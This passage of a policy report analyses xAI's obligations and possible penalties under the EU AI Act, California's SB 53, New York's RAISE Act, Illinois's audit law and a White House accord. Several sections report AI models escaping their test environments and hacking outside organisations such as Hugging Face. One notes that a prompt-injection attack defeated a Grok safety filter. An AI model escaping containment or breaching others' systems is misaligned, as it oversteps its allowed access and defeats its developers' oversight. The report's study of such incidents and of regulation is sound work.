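The Commission's mildest enforcement power is to request information. *Article 91*, a page in the European Commission's online guide to the Act, says a request can cover the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require, and anything else the Commission needs to judge compliance. The request must state its purpose, a deadline and the fines for a wrong or incomplete answer. One request could establish whether xAI has the risk tiers and Security Goal that its framework mentions. Vagueness would also be riskier for xAI in its answer than in a published framework, because an incomplete answer can itself lead to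 a fine.

The Commission can evaluate Grok if the answers are not enough, or after a formal alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts. It may appoint outside evaluators and request access to the model through a programming interface or to its source code.

The Commission can order a provider to comply, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It may talk to the provider first. If the provider then offers commitments that deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter, so an investigation of xAI could end in binding commitments without a finding of a breach.

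Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, fails to answer a request, ignores an order or refuses access to a model. It must first send the provider its preliminary findings and hear the provider's reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. xAI would struggle to plead ignorance of the rules, since its June framework repeats long passages of the Code.

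### What the Digital Omnibus changed

It appears that the Digital Omnibus on AI, a July 2026 regulation that amended the AI Act, did not change these powers. The European Commission labels new and amended passages in its online text of the Act, and Articles 91 and 101 have no such labels.

The Omnibus also gave the AI Office powers over AI systems, meaning finished products such as chatbots. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) explains that the Commission now has sole charge of systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, and of systems that form part of a very large online platform. Grok seems to belong to both groups, because xAI makes the model and the chatbot, and Grok also runs inside X. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (CADE Project) lists exceptions, such as systems for law enforcement and border management, but they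 do not obviously cover a general chatbot.

For these systems, the AI Office can inspect a company's premises. Under Article 75c, it can also impose daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily income or turnover on a company that resists an investigation or ignores a decision. It has five years to act, and for a continuing infringement that period starts when the infringement ends. In October the Commission proposed that each of six investigative steps restart the five-year period, up to a limit of ten years. It planned to adopt the rules by the end of 2026.

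None of this raises the fine for a late Model Report or a framework without risk tiers, because those duties concern models, but it matters more for images. The Omnibus also banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, and Vergnolle writes that the ban took effect in the first week of December 2026. According to the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the ban covers systems built for this purpose and those that foreseeably produce such material and lack adequate safeguards. If the events of January happened again, xAI could no longer defend itself by saying that Grok had only done what its users asked.

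### What xAI gains by signing one chapter

Article 101 requires the Commission to consider commitments made under the Code when it sets a fine. Christoph adds that the Commission promises signatories more trust in its guidelines, while companies that have not signed can expect more requests for information and must give more detail. xAI should be treated as a signatory only on safety and security. On training data and copyright, it is in the same position as Meta, which has not signed any part of the Code.

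Signing the chapter does not protect xAI from a fine, even for a breach of Article 55. It may also make a breach easier to prove, because the chapter's commitments are much more specific than Article 55. Article 101 does not specify whether a broken commitment should raise or lower a fine, but a company that signed the chapter and then ignored parts of it would be unlikely to get a lower one.

### How large could a European fine be?

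The maximum fine under Article 101 is 3 per cent of the provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage is higher when turnover exceeds €500 million.

| Turnover in the preceding year | Highest fine |
|---|---|
| €500 million or less | €15 million |
| €2 billion | €60 million |
| €10 billion | €300 million |
| €25 billion | €750 million |

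The only specific figures for xAI alone are Park's for its contracts to rent computing power to Google and Anthropic, which total about $2.17 billion a month. Each month that both contracts run therefore adds about $65 million to the maximum fine, and a full year would bring it to roughly $780 million, before counting any income from Grok itself.

The maximum fine could depend heavily on when the Commission imposes it. "Preceding financial year" most naturally means the year before the fine, so the limit would depend on 2025 turnover for a fine imposed in December 2026 and on 2026 turnover for one imposed in January 2027. If the rental contracts began in 2026, the limit for xAI alone will rise steeply at the new year.

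If the Commission used the turnover of the whole SpaceX group, it would include income from rockets and satellites, and each additional $10 billion would raise the maximum fine by $300 million. SpaceX is a listed company, so its accounts give the group's turnover, but xAI's own share may be harder to separate.

Article 101 refers to providers and "their" turnover, which points to xAI alone. The Act's provision on AI systems, by contrast, covers "providers forming part of the same undertaking", and in EU competition law an undertaking normally includes a controlling parent company. xAI could argue that lawmakers would have used "undertaking" in Article 101 if they had meant the group. The Commission could reply that fines must be "dissuasive", and that a parent should not be able to reduce a fine by putting its models in a small subsidiary. xAI has the stronger argument on the text. The power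 to fine is only four months old, so the courts have had no real chance to decide.

Either way, the Commission must keep the fine proportionate and consider how serious the infringement was and how long it lasted. A missing changelog alone would therefore not lead to a fine of 3 per cent of turnover.

### How far do California's penalties deter?

Only California's Attorney General can sue a developer for breaking SB 53's publishing and reporting rules. The law firm Steptoe's examples of violations include failing to publish or update a framework, leaving out required disclosures and not reporting a critical safety incident. A customer or campaign group that finds a gap in xAI's framework can complain to the state but cannot sue.

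xAI's California documents have six faults that could count as violations: the missing justification for the June changes, two subjects left out of the framework, the late Grok 4.5 card, the basic facts missing from later cards and the claim about unpublished thresholds. If the Attorney General proved all six and won the maximum each time, xAI would owe $6 million. On Park's figures, the two rental contracts bring in that much in about two hours. The price of computing power also gives some idea of what a developer like xAI spends. At the rate Anthropic reportedly pays, $1 million buys about 35 minutes of the capacity it rents.

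A court could reach a larger total if it counted each day without a justification after 30 July as a separate violation. The penalty for that fault alone could then have reached up to $128 million by 5 December. This would be an aggressive reading for a missing page of explanation, and a court might well reject it.

Even a small penalty can deter when compliance takes little effort. xAI could write the missing justification in an afternoon, so a $1 million penalty is reason enough to do it. But that sum is far too small to make a company delay a flagship model by a week to finish testing or write a fuller card. The Commission can also have a model withdrawn, a power SB 53 does not give the Attorney General.

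Steptoe also mentions that a case could damage goodwill. That may worry xAI more than the penalty, since it sells Grok to businesses and its parent has public shareholders.

### Whistleblowers as a source of evidence

Only xAI's staff can answer some of the most important questions about its compliance, such as whether the thresholds exist, whether xAI ran the missing agent tests on Grok 4.6, and whether Tesla's staff were evaluating Grok 4.5 or simply working with it.

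SB 53 protects certain employees who have "reasonable cause to believe" that their information concerns a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue for an injunction and recover legal fees. Once the employee has made an initial case, the developer must disprove it. The developer must also tell its directors and officers at least every quarter about anonymous internal reports and its response to them. These updates make it harder for directors and officers to claim ignorance later and may leave records that an investigator can request.

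The protection is narrower than the law's supporters wanted. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments reduced the number of people who qualify and weakened the safeguards. The protection covers only staff who handle the risk of critical safety incidents, and xAI's safety team for Grok was reportedly tiny in 2025. With so few people, managers can guess who wrote an anonymous report. An engineer outside the team who noticed a problem might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law instead.

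According to Mätzler, the AI Office has opened a whistleblower tool, a complaint tool and a channel for companies that build on other firms' models to report problems. The last could be particularly useful in xAI's case, because companies that build on its models know whether xAI has given them the technical information it owes them.

### What the AI Office has done so far

The Commission first used its new powers in late August 2026, when it sent requests to some developers of the most advanced models. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports how the technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, described the requests to a news site. The developers had to explain how they stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model. The Commission also asked how much access they give to outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations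 and how they monitor a model after release. xAI's published framework contains little or nothing on the second and third of these.

Virkkunen did not name the companies. She said the Commission had not sent the safety request to every provider because it had already been in close contact with some. If xAI did not receive the request, the Commission may already have had the information it wanted from xAI.

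The Commission sent a separate set of questions about copyright to more than 30 companies. Virkkunen said it had contacted developers that had not published the training data form or had not replied to informal questions about copyright. xAI might have been among them, because summaries appear to be missing for several of its models, but no public statement confirms that it received the questions.

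The Commission's public inquiries since then have concerned other companies. In October it was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The case raises the question of whether the AI Act covers models that escape a test environment. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, relays a report that the Commission later asked both companies for more information on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment and security in response.

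These questions suggest that the AI Office may read Article 55 as requiring a company to revise its risk assessment after an incident, as well as report it. If the Office asked xAI the same questions about the sexualised images, the June framework would be a poor answer because it does not mention the images.

### Investigations under other laws

The European Commission is investigating X and Grok over the images under the Digital Services Act. Vergnolle, writing on 3 December 2026, treated the investigation as still open and as a test of whether the EU can enforce the law at all. Fines under that law can reach 6 per cent of turnover, twice the limit for a model provider under the AI Act. The case is about how a platform handles illegal content and the risks it creates, so a finding against X would not establish that xAI's framework or model cards were inadequate. The evidence might still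 show what xAI knew about the images and when.

Rob Bonta, California's Attorney General, also opened an investigation into the images in January 2026. He enforces SB 53, but the images almost certainly fall outside that statute, so the investigation has to rest on other state laws. His office could still learn from it how xAI tests and changes Grok.

Stan (2026), in *'These firms owe it to the public'*, reports that New York City's council subpoenaed xAI to testify at a hearing on AI safety on 5 October 2026, while Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had agreed to appear under oath. The council cannot enforce either the AI Act or SB 53, but the public would learn more from a sworn answer about who at xAI can stop a release than it does from the June framework.

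Neither investigation is designed to produce the documents that SB 53 and the Code call for. Most of what the public knows about Grok's safeguards still comes from xAI's own cards and framework.

### Why is there no known transparency case against xAI?

No AI Act case against xAI is publicly known. Enforcement in California is harder to judge from outside because the Attorney General can make enquiries or send warnings without announcing them, though a lawsuit under SB 53 would be public.

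The lack of public enforcement in Europe is largely due to timing. The Commission has had its enforcement powers for four months, and the images appeared seven months before it got them. Christoph compares this with the Digital Services Act, under which the Commission opened proceedings against X within months but fined nobody in the first year.

The AI Office also prefers to work in private. The European Commission describes "technical compliance dialogues" with providers, which it has held since 2025, as its first choice of tool and keeps its formal powers for cases where these are not enough. xAI may be improving its documents in response to private criticism. The greater emphasis on the Code in the June framework would fit that, but it would also fit xAI rewriting the document on its own as the August date approached.

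Limited staff may be another reason. Christoph describes the unit that oversees models with systemic risk as small and cites a report that recommended at least 160 staff for this supervision by 2030. A small unit would sensibly deal with agents that had broken into other organisations' systems before a missing changelog.

The AI Office may be silent because xAI has satisfied it, which is the explanation most favourable to xAI. xAI may have sent the office a fuller framework than the one it published, and nothing public rules this out. But the silence is weak evidence that xAI has satisfied the office, because a regulator with other priorities would be just as silent.

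California faces different difficulties. Ziosi and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that the state was starting implementation and still had choices to make, including which companies the policies should cover. The Attorney General would have to prove that xAI trained a model above the compute threshold, then persuade a court that a passage on thresholds or governance was too brief. That is a lot of work for a $1 million penalty. The state may also prefer to wait for the appeals court's ruling on xAI's challenge to the training data law before enforcing a second disclosure law against the same company.

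These reasons apply less to the missing justification for the June changes. The Attorney General could prove that breach with little more than the two versions of the framework, the date of the changes and evidence that xAI published no reasons. xAI's December declaration of compliance would help show that the law applies.

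## What would new laws and agreements make xAI publish?

New York and Illinois have passed the laws that will most change what xAI must publish. From 1 January 2027, New York will require a risk framework that explains xAI's practices "in detail". xAI's June 2026 framework does not explain them in that much detail. From 2028, Illinois will require a yearly independent audit, and xAI will have to publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report. A White House agreement that SpaceX signed should bring in an outside auditor sooner, but the published commitments do not include releasing the results. Three federal bills and proposed changes to SB 53 could go further, but none is law.

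### New York and Illinois

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025 and a major amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Hochul had objected that the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", and the amendment aligned the act with SB 53, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes the three state laws as very similar, apart from Illinois's audits.

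Both new laws use California's tests of training compute and revenue to define a large frontier developer. If California's law covers xAI, the other two states' laws almost certainly do too, because people there also use Grok.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
| Framework | How the developer "approaches" ten subjects | "In detail", how it "handles" the same ten | How it "approaches" the same ten |
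| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Report of a critical safety incident | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Filing that identifies the developer | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Highest penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats |

The most important difference for xAI is in the wording of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. xAI's best defence in California is that a company only has to describe how it "approaches" a subject, so a short description is enough. New York's legislators copied most of California's list but replaced "approaches" and added "in detail". Legislators who copy a text and change one phrase usually intend a different requirement, though a court could treat the change as minor because the amendment was meant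 to match California's law. A framework that mentions risk tiers without stating any would be very hard to defend as a detailed account of how xAI defines its thresholds.

xAI therefore has less than a month to rewrite its framework or risk breaking New York's law on the first day. A rewrite would probably count as a material modification, which means that xAI would have to publish its reasons within 30 days in both states.

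New York and Illinois, like California, require a model card before or at release. They also keep California's exception for outsiders who receive a model mainly to evaluate it, so the status of private betas remains unclear. But being late could bring larger penalties, up to $3 million across the three states for a late card in 2027 and up to $7 million for a repeat. Those sums are still small for xAI. The Illinois statute sets no later start date for model cards or incident reports, so both duties appear to apply there from 1 January 2027.

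Illinois adds a requirement that large developers provide their summaries of risk assessments in machine-readable form, to help others verify claims about a model. Researchers could then compare Grok's results automatically from one model card to the next, and more easily spot a dropped test or a figure copied into the wrong row. The requirement would not stop xAI from changing a test between models.

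New York's filing requirement could show which company operates xAI's models and whether it considers itself a large frontier developer. The state bars such developers from operating a frontier model there unless they have filed a statement of their identity, all their business names and their main owners. It must also publish a list of the companies that have filed. xAI has used several company names in 2026, and its June framework does not mention SB 53. If xAI appears on New York's list, it will have publicly accepted that it is a large frontier developer. The penalty for not filing is only $1,000 a day, which alone gives xAI little reason to file.

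### Illinois's public audit

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires every large developer to hire an independent auditor each year from 1 January 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes that California and New York have no such requirement. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the audit's result. The auditor can see all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published.

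The auditor's report must cover:

- whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's rules on frameworks, model cards and public statements
- any material deviation, with an explanation and recommendations
- the developer's internal controls, including whether it has appointed senior staff to run them and given them enough power
- the methods of the audit, the people who carried it out and their conflicts of interest

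Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy.

Outsiders cannot currently tell whether the safety thresholds xAI cites in the Grok 4.6 card exist, but an auditor who had read the full framework would know. The assessment of senior staff would also show whether anyone at xAI has the authority to enforce the framework, a subject the June version covers in two sentences.

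Illinois's audit tests whether a company complies with the law and its own framework, not whether its models are safe, so a company could pass by following a weak framework. Illinois also uses California's looser verb, "approaches", though that may matter less in practice because xAI is likely to publish a single framework that satisfies the strictest state. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws together already amount to a national standard. If so, New York's law would determine how much xAI writes in its framework, and Illinois's auditor would check whether xAI follows it.

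The law also sets no deadline for the auditor to finish. The first public report on xAI may not appear until late 2028 or early 2029.

### The hack that SB 53 did not cover

In late July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their closed test environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The public learned of the hack because OpenAI chose to disclose it. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes days later. None of these incidents triggered SB 53, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

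Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California officials said the hack did not meet the reporting threshold. This is because the statute defines all four kinds of critical safety incident narrowly. Loss of control is the most obvious description of what happened, but it counts only if it causes death or bodily injury.

New York and Illinois copied these definitions almost word for word. Their 72-hour deadline is much shorter than California's, but it applies to the same few events. If an unreleased version of Grok hacked another company in 2027 without injuring anyone, xAI would probably not have to report it in any of the three states.

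OpenAI, which had once opposed SB 53, asked California in August to extend it to models that are still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor those models for serious incidents, which OpenAI defined as "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose confidential information. OpenAI also asked for stronger cybersecurity protections throughout development to stop models from bypassing a company's internal security controls. The definition of a serious incident closely fits the July hack but may be too narrow, since it would not cover a model that sabotaged only its own developer's systems.

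State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Pho's news site, Mission Local, that Governor Newsom had made a mistake by vetoing the earlier SB 1047 and signing a narrower law. Neither a broader law nor OpenAI's amendment appears to have been enacted by early December.

OpenAI's amendment would matter to xAI because xAI uses unfinished models for real work. A checkpoint of Grok 4.6 wrote changes to the software that now runs Grok for the public, and xAI has not described how it supervised that experiment. A duty to monitor such models would require xAI to have a procedure for doing so. Because incident reports are confidential, the public would see that procedure only if California also required companies to describe the monitoring in their frameworks.

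*Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, deals with the wider problem of checking what companies say. It describes SB 53 as a "trust but verify" law, under which companies choose their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and public bodies check it. The report recommends that California build up the organisations that evaluate models, make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. xAI publishes test scores on automated AI research but no assessment of the risk.

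These recommendations would mainly give the state better information. They could still change what xAI publishes if California decided how detailed a framework must be. Michael Chen, a member of the writing group, now works at Cal OES, so the agency should at least consider the ideas.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). SpaceX owns xAI, which develops SpaceX's frontier models, so the commitments should cover Grok.

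The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some. The first two columns below come from Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

| Deadline | Commitment | Does it involve publishing anything? |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | No |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | No |
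| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | Yes, the roadmap |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | No |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have independent directors meet as a committee and check that the company is complying | No |

None of these commitments would require audit results to be published, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. SpaceX could meet its commitment by hiring an auditor on 31 December and never publish a finding. It could choose to publish one, but xAI's record gives little reason to expect that.

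The accord is also a weak promise. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of it as "nonbinding", and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of its terms as "police yourselves". The White House is considering whether to make the framework binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. In October the task force also told AI companies to report incidents to the government, which does not require them to disclose those incidents publicly (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

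State law could still make some of this work public. California and New York both require a framework to cover the use of third parties to assess catastrophic risk. If SpaceX's auditor does that kind of assessment, xAI would be omitting something it actually does if it continued to leave the subject out of its framework. The framework should also at least outline the new internal standards if they govern how xAI limits catastrophic risk. The board committee would also help show whether SpaceX's board oversees Grok's safety.

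Because the accord is voluntary, it is unlikely to replace Illinois's audit. An earlier Illinois General Assembly text of the bill lets a company comply through a federal law, regulation or guidance document only if that document requires equivalent independent audits.

### Three federal proposals

Members of Congress have made three major proposals on frontier AI. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up model evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, so xAI's duties in California, New York and Illinois would continue.

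- **FRONTIER Act:** Representative Lori Trahan's revised bill sets no binding federal safety standards. xAI would have to deal with federal evaluations, but the bill would not itself fix the thresholds that are missing from xAI's framework.
- **MONITOR Act:** Senator Adam Schiff's bill would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. xAI would need to give the regulator its evidence before launch, so it could no longer finish its safety documents six days afterwards.
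- **SAFE AI Act:** this discussion draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies. They could see xAI's internal tests and decisions directly. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

Under all three proposals, the government would learn more about Grok than the public would. Evaluations and approvals produce records for a regulator, and the public would benefit only if the final law also required the regulator or the company to publish them. None of the proposals has been enacted, and one is still a discussion draft, so xAI has no reason to change its documents for them yet.

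### The case against more disclosure

Publishing more about safeguards can help people defeat them. In the Grok 4.1 card, xAI disclosed that its filter missed 20 per cent of restricted biology questions when they included prompt injection. That figure is useful to researchers, but attackers can also learn from it which method to try. A detailed list of the steps at which xAI blocks a weapons project would carry a similar risk. The state laws address this risk by allowing redactions. The risk justifies redacting parts of a detailed framework, but not publishing one with as little detail as xAI's.

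Trade secrets are a weaker objection here than they are for training data. A rival might learn something from xAI's test methods, but little from a statement of who can stop a release. The more serious legal risk is xAI's free-speech argument in its case against California's training data law. If the courts accepted that argument broadly, New York's requirement for detail might be even easier to challenge than SB 53, because it compels companies to say more.

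The best-supported objection is that more rules will produce more paperwork and no more safety. xAI's June framework already repeats whole lists from the EU Code and shares passages with OpenAI's framework, but contains little information about Grok. Asking for more detail could produce longer documents of the same kind. The laws also require companies to summarise the tests they run but set no minimum number, which gives companies some reason to run fewer. xAI published unflattering results from its audit of Grok 4.20 and nothing comparable for the next two models. Disclosure rules did not prevent this, though there is no evidence that they caused it.

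Compliance also takes time. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe the state laws as an emerging patchwork. A safety team as small as Grok's reportedly was in 2025 might have to choose between testing a model and preparing filings for three states. A company with SpaceX's resources, though, would do better to hire more people.

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" because AI changes too fast for prescriptive rules. That is a reason not to fix particular tests or scores in a statute, but it is compatible with requiring xAI to state the thresholds it says it already uses.

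These objections justify keeping test questions, filter designs and some results private, but not leaving out a model's supported languages, the reasons for a new framework or the job title of the person who approves a release. Audits best address the worry about paperwork because they compare documents with practice, but Illinois's audits will not begin until 2028.

### Which gaps would close?

Existing duties cover most of the gaps in xAI's documents, so closing them depends more on enforcement than on new law. New York's law adds the most pressure in the short term. In the table, "No" means that no current duty or enacted measure would clearly make xAI publish more.

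xAI would still not have to publish its tests for manipulation, because all three states leave manipulation out of their definitions of catastrophic risk and the Code lets xAI report the tests privately. It would also not have to name the outsiders who test Grok. Illinois requires a list of the people who carry out the compliance audit, but they need not be the people who evaluated the model. Incidents such as the sexualised images could also go unreported to the public. New York's regulator may consider requiring companies to publish information after critical safety incidents, but the images would not meet the state's definition of one.

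| Gap in xAI's documents | Existing duty | New measure | Would xAI have to tell the public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefined thresholds | SB 53 framework; risk tiers under the Code | New York's "in detail" rule, 2027; Illinois audit, 2028 | Yes, with redactions |
| Late model cards | SB 53, by the time of release | Same deadline in New York and Illinois, 2027, with higher penalties for repeats | Yes |
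| Missing risk: crimes a model commits by itself | SB 53 framework | New York's "in detail" rule, 2027 | Yes |
| Missing risk: manipulation | The Code, mainly through confidential reports | None | No |
| Unnamed evaluators | SB 53 requires the extent of their involvement; the Code requires selection criteria | Illinois audit, 2028, names only the auditors | No, not the names of model testers |
| Thin governance | SB 53 framework; responsibilities under the Code | New York, 2027; Illinois audit, 2028; the accord's board committee, voluntary | Yes |
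| Vague or missing training data summaries | The EU template; California's AB 2013, which xAI is challenging | None | Yes, under existing law |
| Incidents like the sexualised images | Probably a confidential report to the AI Office | None | No |
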